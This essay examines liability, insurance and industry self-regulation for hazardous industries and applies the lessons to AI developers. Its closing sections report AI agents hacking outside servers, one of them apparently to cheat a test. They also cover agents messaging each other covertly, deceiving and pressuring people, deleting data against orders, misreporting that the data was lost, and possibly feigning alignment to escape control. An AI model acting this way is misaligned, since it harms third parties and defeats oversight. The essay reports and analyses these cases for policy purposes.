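In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) tested this remedy on the Texas oil and gas industry. A law passed in June 2001 required every operator to hold a bond, a form of insurance in which an outside company guarantees payment. The rule took effect in March 2002 and applied to each firm when it next renewed its annual licence. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, so firms couldn't choose when to comply. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of firms that already had bonds with that of firms not yet due to renew.

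Most of the roughly 8,000 operators were tiny. The smallest fifth earned less than about $27,000 a year each, in 2010 dollars, while the largest operator earned over $2 billion. According to the paper's online appendix, the requirement raised the share of firms leaving the industry that year by 5 to 7 percentage points, from a base of about 10%. About 28% of the smallest fifth left, compared with 7% of the largest fifth. The smallest 80% of firms also cut their output by about 5%.

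Departing firms used to leave behind many unplugged "orphan" wells, which the state might have to deal with. The number of orphan wells per lease fell by 65%. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23%, and blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas) fell by 69%.

The evidence on blowouts is weaker than the rest because Boomhower could count them only statewide, not by firm. Comparing Texas with Louisiana, which had no such law, lowers the estimated reduction to 51%.

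Better behaviour explains only part of the improvement. According to *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, insurers set premiums partly by a driller's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage. The firms with the worst environmental records left the market, and production moved to larger firms that kept the rules. This shift selected for prudent firms without each reckless firm having to have a disaster first.

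Texas insurers had a great advantage, though, because oil wells are numerous and familiar, and their accidents are mostly small. An insurer can learn from drillers' records which ones are careless. That would be much harder with a technology that has never had the kind of accident being insured against.

### Moving the danger into a smaller company

A large firm can avoid liability by handing its most dangerous work to a company with too few assets to pay damages. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for signs of this in industries with hazards such as workplace carcinogens, which may take decades to cause disease and so give a firm time to separate its assets from the dangerous work. Using US data from 1967 to 1980, they linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky industries.

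Later theoretical work showed that stricter liability can draw new firms into a hazardous industry through ordinary market forces, even if every firm could pay its damages in full. The appearance of new small firms therefore doesn't prove that large ones were avoiding liability.

Some individual cases are clear, however. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) describes how Allied Chemical hired Life Sciences Products, a small company owned by two former Allied employees, to make the pesticide Kepone in 1973. Pesticide dust covered the factory floor, and fumes occasionally stopped traffic nearby. The US Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company never paid because by then it was worth $32. The accident put Life Sciences out of business but not Allied, so the only company eliminated was one that Allied could easily replace.

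Alberini and Austin also compared chemical spills across American states between 1987 and 1995. Strict liability, which makes a polluter pay even if it took reasonable care, at first appeared to do no good, because states with serious spills were more likely to adopt it. After allowing for this, they found that it made spills less severe. They also found signs that small firms, which had less to lose, were taking on the riskier work.

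Oil and gas firms still seem able to escape liability in the same way. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) finds that low-revenue American wells are especially likely to pass to low-revenue firms. The transferred wells keep producing similar amounts, but their new owners are less likely to plug them.

### The American cap on nuclear liability

Nuclear power is the best-known case of a government deliberately limiting an industry's liability. The US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because electricity companies and reactor suppliers would not build plants without it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a plant's owner must carry $500 million of insurance for each site. If the damage from an accident exceeds that, the owners of all the country's large reactors cover the excess, paying an equal amount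 per reactor up to about $166 million. With 95 reactors in the pool, the insurance and these payments together provide up to about $16.3 billion. Congress would decide whether and how to pay for anything beyond that.

Suppose an accident at a plant with one reactor does $10 billion of damage to the public. The plant's insurance pays the first $500 million, and each of the 95 reactors owes $100 million. The operator that caused the accident pays 1% of the damage, the same as an operator on the other side of the country that did everything right. It also loses its own reactor, which insurance may cover only partly. But the liability payments shift most of the public's losses to competing operators and don't help careful operators gain ground on careless ones.

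Supporters argue that the pool gives victims a reliable source of money, whereas through ordinary lawsuits they might be paid later or not at all. After a severe release of radiation, operators must also give up most of their legal defences. Payments may still be slow. No reactor has to contribute more than $24.7 million a year, so collecting the maximum would take nearly seven years. No American accident has yet exceeded the first layer of insurance. Three Mile Island produced the largest claims, about $71 million in current dollars.

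The economist Anthony Heyes argued against the cap on nuclear liability in the magazine *Regulation* (2002). Congress had meant the cap to protect an infant industry for ten years, but it was still in place 45 years later. Vice President Dick Cheney had said that nobody would invest in nuclear plants without it. Heyes replied that even if this was true, it didn't justify keeping the cap unless someone also showed that the plants were worth having. A firm that doesn't pay for the worst accidents has less reason to prevent them, so prevention depends more on safety regulators.

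Nobody knows how large the subsidy is. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, put it at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982. They used the premiums operators paid for their existing insurance to estimate what insurers would charge to cover the rest. Heyes later helped write a correction that cut their estimates to about a tenth, then warned in *Regulation* against trusting either result. Both assume that insurers know the true odds of a meltdown, and Heyes was sure they don't.

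Econlib has reported a less familiar argument that the liability cap discourages people from living near reactors, and so reduces the harm an accident could do. A reader objected that taxpayers cover damages above the cap. If people near the plant expect full compensation from the government, the cap gives them no reason to live elsewhere.

### Unlimited liability in Japan

Japanese law makes the owner of a nuclear plant liable for all the damage from an accident, whether or not the owner was careless. But corporate law limits what shareholders can lose. Ramseyer (2012), in *Why Power Companies Build Nuclear Reactors on Fault Lines*, concludes that a private operator in practice pays no more than its net assets would fetch in a fire sale. Two months before the Fukushima Daiichi accident, the plant's operator, TEPCO, had a stock-market value of 3.2 trillion yen, about a seventh of the government's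 later estimate of the total cost.

Ramseyer argues that TEPCO acted rationally when it put reactors on a coast where tsunamis of 38 and 29 metres had struck in 1896 and 1933. The company would collect the profits in ordinary years, and a disaster could not cost it more than it owned. Ramseyer adds that government ownership wouldn't necessarily help, because voters who enjoy cheap electricity may live far from the reactors.

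Limited liability may allow a firm to be careless, but it doesn't explain why TEPCO was careless and Tohoku Electric wasn't. Tohoku Electric, which owns the Onagawa plant, was also a private company and was worth less than a third as much as TEPCO, so it had even less to lose. Yet it built Onagawa's reactors high enough to survive the same tsunami.

### Losses for operators that had no accident

Investors who expect an accident to hurt a whole industry sell shares in all its companies, so share prices roughly measure the loss to innocent rivals. The results for Three Mile Island are mixed. Bowen, Castanias and Daley (1983), in *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island*, note that regulators tightened safety rules and utilities cancelled several planned reactors. *Investor perceptions of nuclear power* reports that utilities with reactors lost value relative to those without,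 both in March 1979 and in the summer of 1980, when investors realised that a similar accident could cost over $1 billion to clean up and that only part of this could be insured.

Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1986), in *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, also found a drop immediately after the accident when they used the usual method. The drop disappeared when they corrected for changes in how risky the shares were and for patterns in successive returns. But the corrected figures show no loss even for GPU, whose $700 million reactor had just melted, so the test could easily have missed smaller losses at its rivals.

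According to *The Impact of "Three Mile Island" Upon Electric Utilities' Cost of Capital*, the accident mattered only to the firm involved, because utility shares moved with the wider market in much the same way before and after it. This shows that investors with many different shares had little to fear, but other nuclear utilities may still have lost value.

Nuclear accidents have also lowered the share prices of other utilities. *The effect of the Japan 2011 disaster on nuclear and alternative energy* (Wimmer, 2011) cites earlier research in which American utility shares fell after Chernobyl, regardless of how much of the companies' capacity was nuclear. After Fukushima, Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer (2012) found losses among nuclear utilities in France, Germany and Japan but only weak evidence of them in the United States. *The effect of the Fukushima nuclear accident on stock prices* reports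 that shares in Japanese utilities with nuclear plants fell more sharply than shares in those without, although the accident had not directly damaged any of these companies.

Governments caused much of this loss. Germany immediately shut almost half its reactors and within three months decided to close them all by 2022. Chubu Electric stopped its Hamaoka plant at the Japanese government's request, though the plant had not had an accident. For almost two years from September 2013, no reactor in Japan produced electricity.

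In Germany, renewable energy companies gained while nuclear companies lost, so the outcome depended on which technology a company used. The share-price studies compare utilities by how much nuclear capacity they owned, and provide no evidence that investors or governments spared the careful ones.

### Can an industry police itself?

A firm that expects to suffer for its rivals' accidents has good reason to monitor their safety. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after Three Mile Island. Its inspectors visit every plant and give the management a confidential rating, which the operators' own insurance company considers when setting premiums. Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO is titled *Hostages of Each Other*.

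INPO can be harsh with its members. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO blamed the company's senior managers, and the chief executive left the following year.

Emergency shutdowns at American reactors fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the end of the 1990s. INPO probably contributed, but it's hard to say how much, because the government tightened its own rules over the same period and every American operator belonged to INPO, which left no non-members for comparison. INPO's visits also didn't prevent a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

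The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, is easier to test because many companies did not join. Canadian chemical companies started it after Bhopal, and American ones adopted it in 1988. Members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety, but for years no outsider checked whether they did. In 2000 the management researchers Andrew King and Michael Lenox reported that members were improving their environmental record more slowly than non-members.

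Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. In a separate study, they found that membership cut accidents by about 69%. One possible reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant while pollution mostly harms the neighbours, but neither study tested this.

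AI companies may also come to share a reputation. Trout writes of an "AI Three Mile Island" that would damage the whole industry, and each developer would like the others to pay for preventing it. In some ways AI developers are more like chemical companies than the nuclear operators of 1979. Most of those operators had regional monopolies, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers, whereas AI developers compete for customers and have no equivalent of INPO's inspections backed by a government licence.

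### Which AI accidents customers can punish

Trout sorts accidents by who suffers and how large the harm is. The table gives the AI examples.

| | Harm to customers | Harm to third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A customer follows a model's bad advice and suffers a minor harm | A model reproduces someone else's copyrighted material |
| Rare, and over $100 million | A firm's AI coding agent, bought from another company, introduces a bug that shuts down a major technology platform | A model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it |

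Markets do more to prevent the accidents in the middle column because the victims are the developer's customers. Customers who expect a product to hurt them will pay less for it or buy from somebody else. A reputation for safety can earn money, and in the simplest economic models this alone is enough to make firms take the right amount of care. But customers often can't tell how safe a product is, and Trout cites research in which reputation works less well as competition increases.

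People who never bought the product have no such power. Trout therefore expects liability to matter most when these third parties are harmed. Trout expects insurance to help most when that harm is a rare catastrophe, because developers may underestimate the odds and may be unable to pay for the damage.

The line between the columns is not always clear. If a bug in a coding agent shuts down a bank, the bank can switch to another agent, but its depositors, who may never have heard of the developer, also lose access to their money.

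### The case for suing after a near miss

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that AI developers should be strictly liable for the harm their systems cause. American law already treats blasting with dynamite and keeping tigers this way. Under ordinary negligence law, victims must prove that a developer failed to take a reasonable precaution. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that there may be no known precaution that works. A court is also unlikely to ask whether it was reasonable to build the system at all. Strict liability would leave that judgment to the developer, who knows most about the risks and would have to pay if it judged them badly.

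Weil responds to the objection that this would slow innovation by arguing that it would do so only when the expected harm comes close to the benefits, and that developers should slow down in those cases. Strict liability also fits Tan's recommendation for AI races, which is to penalize only the deployer.

Strict liability doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem, so Weil also proposes punitive damages for near misses. Suppose an AI system running a clinical trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer serious side effects. The developer could afford to compensate them, but the incident shows that it released a system that deceives and coerces people. Weil would make the developer pay for the injuries and also for the catastrophe its system could have caused.

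Punitive damages for near misses can match the expected harm from catastrophes only if near misses are much more common. Suppose a developer can pay at most $10 billion, and a catastrophe would kill a million people, a loss of $10 trillion if society values each life at $10 million. If there are 1,000 near misses for every such catastrophe, charging $10 billion for each near miss makes the developer's expected payments equal to the expected harm. If there are only ten, the payments cover a hundredth of it. Weil accepts that punitive damages would then fail and that governments might have to approve AI systems before release.

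Near misses may be rarest for the most dangerous systems. Weil notes that an AI that understands its situation might pretend to serve its users until it has a chance to escape their control, and a court would then have no earlier near miss to punish. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses that outsiders hadn't noticed.

But if near misses do come to light, punitive damages could deter recklessness and also drive reckless developers out of business before their worst accident. Damages of $10 billion would ruin a company that can pay no more than that, even if the incident left its rivals and most of the public unharmed.

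Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, are less hopeful about lawsuits. Courts are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and judges sometimes limit damages that seem enormous. A person whose bank details were stolen may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose AI it was. Cases can take years, and most end in settlements that create no new law. If they had to choose, van der Merwe and colleagues would probably prefer regulation, with lawsuits filling the gap until it is in place and supplementing it afterwards.

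Governments that build AI themselves are harder to deter with liability. Weil observes that the law usually protects governments from being sued, and that officials care more about politics than about damages.

### What insurers will cover and what developers could pay

Many insurers would rather not cover AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability insurance.

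Insurers can afford a few large losses if most of their customers have none, but a fault in one popular AI model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. When an insurer excludes that risk, the loss falls on the business that used or built the model, or on the victims if that business can't pay. The Price-Anderson pool provides cover for nuclear accidents, which American insurers also exclude, but nobody has set up a similar pool for AI.

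Trout proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes only, ideally from a single insurer that the main developers own together. Such an insurer could pay for safety research that no developer would fund alone, and it would have no stake in which of them won the race. It would have the same weakness as the nuclear pool unless it charged careless developers more, which would require identifying them. Trout admits that insurers have sometimes competed by charging too little, and have even helped customers hide information.

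Some developers could pay far more than others. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, made over $100 billion in profit in 2025, so a $20 billion accident would hurt but not bankrupt it. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion. Victims could not collect that valuation, because it depends on the profits investors expect, and a catastrophe could end those expectations overnight. If Anthropic's value fell by nine-tenths, as TEPCO's did, $38 billion would be left. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks, though one of its sources said the figure was much lower.

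Even $38 billion would cover only 3,800 deaths at $10 million each. A rich developer could therefore pay damages for a serious software failure, but only a tiny fraction of the damages for a pandemic that its model helped to start.

After a large enough catastrophe, nobody could collect damages. As Weil says, there would be no one to sue over human extinction, and a smaller catastrophe could still destroy the courts. Punitive damages for near misses can't realistically make up for this. At $10 million per life, eight billion lives come to $80 quadrillion, so it would take eight million fines of $10 billion each to cover every extinction.

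Compulsory insurance has the same gap, because an insurer that would not survive a catastrophe to pay the claims has no reason to charge for the risk. The premium would be the same whether or not the developer's system might kill everyone. A government that wanted developers to take account of that risk would have to charge them for it in advance or forbid them from taking it.

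## AI incidents so far and who bore the harm

AI accidents so far have been small enough for customers, courts and regulators to handle one at a time, so there is some evidence about which developers faced consequences for theirs. In this section, "the actor" means the company that built or ran the system, except in one case where a government agency ran it.

| Case | Who bore the harm | How far it spread | What stopped it | Cost to the actor |
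|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | The firm's owners | 154 stocks, for 45 minutes | Staff shut the program down | Over $460 million and its independence |
| Uber, 2018 | A pedestrian, who died | One road | Arizona suspended the tests | A settlement and its Arizona operation |
| Cruise, 2023 | A pedestrian, who was badly hurt | One road | California suspended its permits | Its permits, its chief executive and later its funding |
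| Replit, 2025 | One customer | One database | The customer restored the data | A refund and bad publicity |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Hugging Face and several other services | Dozens of servers at Hugging Face alone | Hugging Face's security team | An investigation, delayed training and lawsuits |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Three outside organisations | At least 15 computers | The test runs ended | A review and a halt to some tests |
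| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Software developers and other internet users | 10 of 122 test runs | Wary people, then a security alert | An investigation and stricter tests |

### A trading program that ruined its owner

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. On 1 August 2012 it introduced new trading software, but a technician had failed to install it on one of eight servers. An obsolete program on that server began sending out orders and didn't stop. In 45 minutes Knight made four million unwanted trades, which cost it over $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them.

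Knight's shares fell by about three-quarters in two days. Investors rescued the firm with $400 million in return for over two-thirds of it. One of them, the rival trading firm Getco, merged with Knight the following year. The disaster ruined the careless firm, while some of its rivals made money because they happened to be on the other side of its orders.

Knight bore its loss itself partly because the stock exchanges cancelled its trades in only six stocks, the ones whose prices had moved furthest, and it had to honour the rest. If the exchanges had cancelled all the trades, Knight would have recovered much of its money at the expense of traders who had done nothing wrong.

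Knight's program followed fixed instructions, so it wasn't AI in the modern sense.

### A coding agent that deleted its user's data

Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software for its customers. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, was trying it out when it deleted a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin had repeatedly told it not to change anything. The agent's messages then wrongly stated that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it.

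This counts as a private loss if Lemkin is the actor, but not if Replit is. Lemkin had given an experimental agent access to live data and bore the resulting harm. Replit, which built the agent and made that access possible, lost very little. Its chief executive apologised, gave Lemkin a refund, and separated customers' test databases from their live ones. Two months later, investors valued the company at $3 billion.

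Replit fixed the fault quickly, probably because Lemkin had a large audience and could take his business elsewhere. A little-known customer might have had less influence.

### Four self-driving programmes

Self-driving cars are the closest AI has come to an industry where careless firms fell behind their competitors. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. American safety investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash. Uber's software never classified her as a pedestrian, partly because its designers hadn't accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The backup driver was watching a video on a phone.

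Arizona suspended Uber's tests, and Uber closed its operation there. Uber settled with Herzberg's relatives for an undisclosed sum. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. In December 2020 Uber handed its self-driving unit to another company, Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal.

Cruise, which belonged to General Motors (GM), had its worst accident in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, and the company's chief executive resigned the next month. GM had spent over $10 billion on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

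Alphabet's Waymo was by then providing over 150,000 paid rides a week. Its own researchers found that in 56.7 million miles of driving, its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. Waymo has an interest in that result. In December 2025 it recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, and the next month one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Investors still valued Waymo at $126 billion in February 2026.

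Regulators did the most to keep the harm from spreading from Cruise to Waymo, because they acted only against Cruise. After Fukushima, by contrast, Germany's government closed careful nuclear plants along with careless ones. California had another reason to single out Cruise, because officials said the company hadn't shown them footage of the dragging. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with a federal agency and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. The fine was tiny compared with GM's $10 billion, but for every month without permits, Cruise also had to pay staff who couldn't run a service. Uber's earlier crash had briefly harmed rivals too, as Toyota and Nvidia paused their own tests on public roads.

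Customers played a smaller part. Uber's test car wasn't carrying any, and the suspension halted Cruise's service before its passengers had much chance to abandon it. They could switch to Waymo afterwards, which made it harder for Cruise to return. When GM gave up on the service, it cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

Money may explain which self-driving companies survived better than their caution or their accidents do. Uber was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year on self-driving when the pandemic hit its main business. Argo AI, a competitor backed by Ford and Volkswagen, had no famous accident but closed in 2022 because its owners no longer wanted to fund it. Alphabet could afford to fund Waymo for well over a decade without a profit. If Alphabet had owned Cruise and GM had owned Waymo, Waymo might have closed instead, despite being the more careful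 company.

Tesla, by contrast, has suffered little as a company from crashes involving its Autopilot system. In 2024 the US road safety regulator reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot had apparently played a role. Autopilot requires a human driver to stay alert, so Tesla has usually been able to blame the driver. In August 2025 a Florida jury nevertheless ordered it to pay $243 million over a crash that killed one person and badly injured another. That was less than two weeks of Tesla's 2024 profit, and the company has since been worth over a trillion dollars.

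One death led Uber to close a whole operation, while Tesla kept selling its system after many more deaths. This doesn't show that Tesla's cars are more dangerous per mile than Uber's were, because Tesla had millions of cars on the road and Uber had a small test fleet.

### When nobody can measure the harm

Harm from self-driving cars is easier to count because a crash has a time, a place and a victim. The recommendation systems that choose what people see on social media may do far more harm, but it's very hard to say how much, or to whom.

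In 2018 UN investigators concluded that social media had played a significant part in spreading hatred before the Myanmar army's mass killings of Rohingya Muslims. Facebook, the main platform there, accepted that it hadn't done enough to stop people using it to incite violence. But because people wrote the hateful posts and soldiers did the killing, working out Facebook's share of the deaths would require knowing what would have happened if its software had ranked the posts differently.

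Researchers have run that kind of experiment on less extreme outcomes. Before the 2020 American election, they showed thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order instead of the usual ranking. After three months, their political attitudes had hardly changed. However, the experiment couldn't detect effects on society, because everyone else kept the ranked feed. Critics later pointed out that Meta, which owns both platforms, had also temporarily changed that ranking during the study.

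The same experiment found that people spent much less time on the platforms without the usual ranking. Companies like Meta sell advertising, so one that dropped the ranking on its own would lose revenue to rivals that kept it. So even if the ranking is harmful, companies have a financial reason to keep it, whereas Knight Capital lost money from its own faulty program.

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

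In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was using a set of problems called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but failed to do either.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble back two months. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note for other agents in a system they shared. Later that month an OpenAI team noticed more such messages and unauthorized internet access. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared system. The managers who handled the crash didn't know about the messages, so they had the system repaired and let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents were communicating and online again.

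METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The attack peaked on 11 July and wound down the next day as many test runs ended. The agents reached dozens of servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and copied some private test material to a public page.

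Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion. The company announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face first tried to use Anthropic's models in its defence, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it turned to a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The safeguards did not distinguish analysing an attack from launching one, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*

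The agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters between 13 and 19 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, a security alert on 19 July led it to the agents, and it told Hugging Face after linking them to the attack the next day. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that OpenAI instead learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Either way, OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

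Besides attacking Hugging Face, the agents took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company. OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used accounts on four other services during the incident, but had only read data on two of them. It said it had found nothing else as serious as the attack on Hugging Face.

### Why the agents did it

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. ExploitGym has 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the problems the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. METR reports that some of those 198 were impossible because of mistakes in the test.

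OpenAI initially said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers. METR's investigators concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at getting information about the program that would score the agents' work. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers but mistakenly expected the program to check how they got them. The attack therefore couldn't have improved their scores.

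OpenAI accepts that its models were misaligned, in that they pursued aims it hadn't intended. It also blames itself for leaving out safeguards that it uses in its public products and for not monitoring the agents' written reasoning during the test. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

METR's report is the best outside check on OpenAI's account, but it is limited. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read over a thousand very long records, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. They didn't examine the attack on OpenAI's own systems or confirm what OpenAI later published. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says that any removal important to the conclusions is noted in the report.

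### Anthropic finds three break-ins of its own

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, found all three incidents by the next day, and sent notifications on 27 July. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything.

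In the most serious case, the test involved an invented company that happened to have the same name as a real one. In four runs, the model Claude Opus 4.7 entered the real company's systems, took passwords or similar credentials, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 put a harmful program on a public website, where it stayed for about an hour until the website's own security removed it. The program ran on 15 computers, including one at a security company, and gave the model a way into that company's systems. In the third case, an unreleased research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

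Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran these test environments. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but Irregular's machines were online. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and points out that its models didn't have to break out of anything. Axios originally reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* that the models had escaped, but later corrected this.

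That explains how the models reached real companies, but it explains less well why Opus 4.7 continued. In all four of its runs, its written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic admits that even the research model went further than it should have before stopping. Anthropic was also seeking a review by METR, since until then the public had only the company's own interpretation.

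OpenAI had a similar accident with the same contractor, Irregular. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that an OpenAI model in one of Irregular's tests broke into a real website with the same name as an invented company. The two rival developers had both relied on Irregular, and a misunderstanding about internet access led to both accidents.

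### A government test goes wrong

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models between 25 and 28 July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions outside the exercise, across ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

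The worst incident began when an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project. It invented people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve the change, but the volunteer refused. The agent also tried to get other people to run harmful code. One of them grew suspicious and opened it only in a secure environment. On 28 July, an alert about unusual data leaving AISI's network led staff to the agents, and the staff shut down every run within an hour.

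AISI found no real harm to anyone, though it says harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible without breaking the rules, but the agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

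The actor is harder to identify here than in the other cases. Anthropic and OpenAI built the models, but AISI chose the conditions. If the volunteer had approved the harmful code, the first to suffer would have been the software's users, who had no connection with any of the three organizations.

### What the incidents have cost the developers

The known cost to OpenAI is small. By early August it had spent 3 million hours of computing time on the investigation, which experts interviewed for *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) valued at between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI may simply have taken the time from its research budget. But it was preparing to sell shares to the public, so a loss of trust could cost its owners much more.

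Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million and the full record of what its agents had done, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The request was not a lawsuit, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI agreed to either part.

A public interest law group sued OpenAI in September, Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The group wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

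California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of endangering the public and misleading people about its tests. The state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The victims it names include the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and Australian government websites. The state also says OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that agents entered their systems and in some cases accessed employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

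California wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from them, and pay $2,500 per violation. The fines would total only $200,000 if a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, but they could be enormous if it counted each person OpenAI misled. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone (2026) that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory had found.

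The European Union has treated OpenAI and Anthropic more alike. In October the European Commission asked both for information, and it was still assessing their replies in early December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of yearly sales but exempts research. People familiar with the case say the Commission could still argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research, though lawyers doubt that the law reaches that far.

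OpenAI's sales in 2025 were about $13 billion, so a 3% fine would be around $390 million. Adding the $100 million that Hugging Face wants and the $15 million of computing brings the total to about $500 million. That is slightly more than Knight Capital lost in 45 minutes, but only about 0.1% of the $500 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in October 2025. If a reckless firm grows by 50% in each period without a disaster, the formula used for Union Carbide shows that, with a loss this small, cautious firms would gain on reckless ones only if the chance of disaster in each period were above 99.8%.

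The delays may have hurt OpenAI much more than that. It paused some of its training, moved staff to safety and security, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run. A developer that loses weeks while its rivals carry on loses ground in the race. Anthropic lost some time too, because it stopped the tests that could reach the internet. But OpenAI chose to pause, so the size of this setback depended on how seriously it took the danger. A more reckless company could have fixed the immediate fault and resumed training the next day.

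None of this came from customers. OpenAI says the attack didn't affect their data or interrupt its products, so customers had no losses of their own to raise. Most of the victims were outsiders, the group Trout expects markets to protect least.

### A record that companies mostly write themselves

Most of what the public knows about the 2026 incidents comes from the companies responsible. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure, and a developer that never searches its records won't find incidents to report. By contrast, American law has required companies to report crashes of automated cars since 2021, and Cruise committed a crime by filing a false report about one.

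Counts of AI incidents are probably too low. METR has documented 44 incidents across the major developers in which agents defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). California's figure for OpenAI alone is nearly twice that, though the two probably count different things. California also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of every incident it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with access to the models and their training data.

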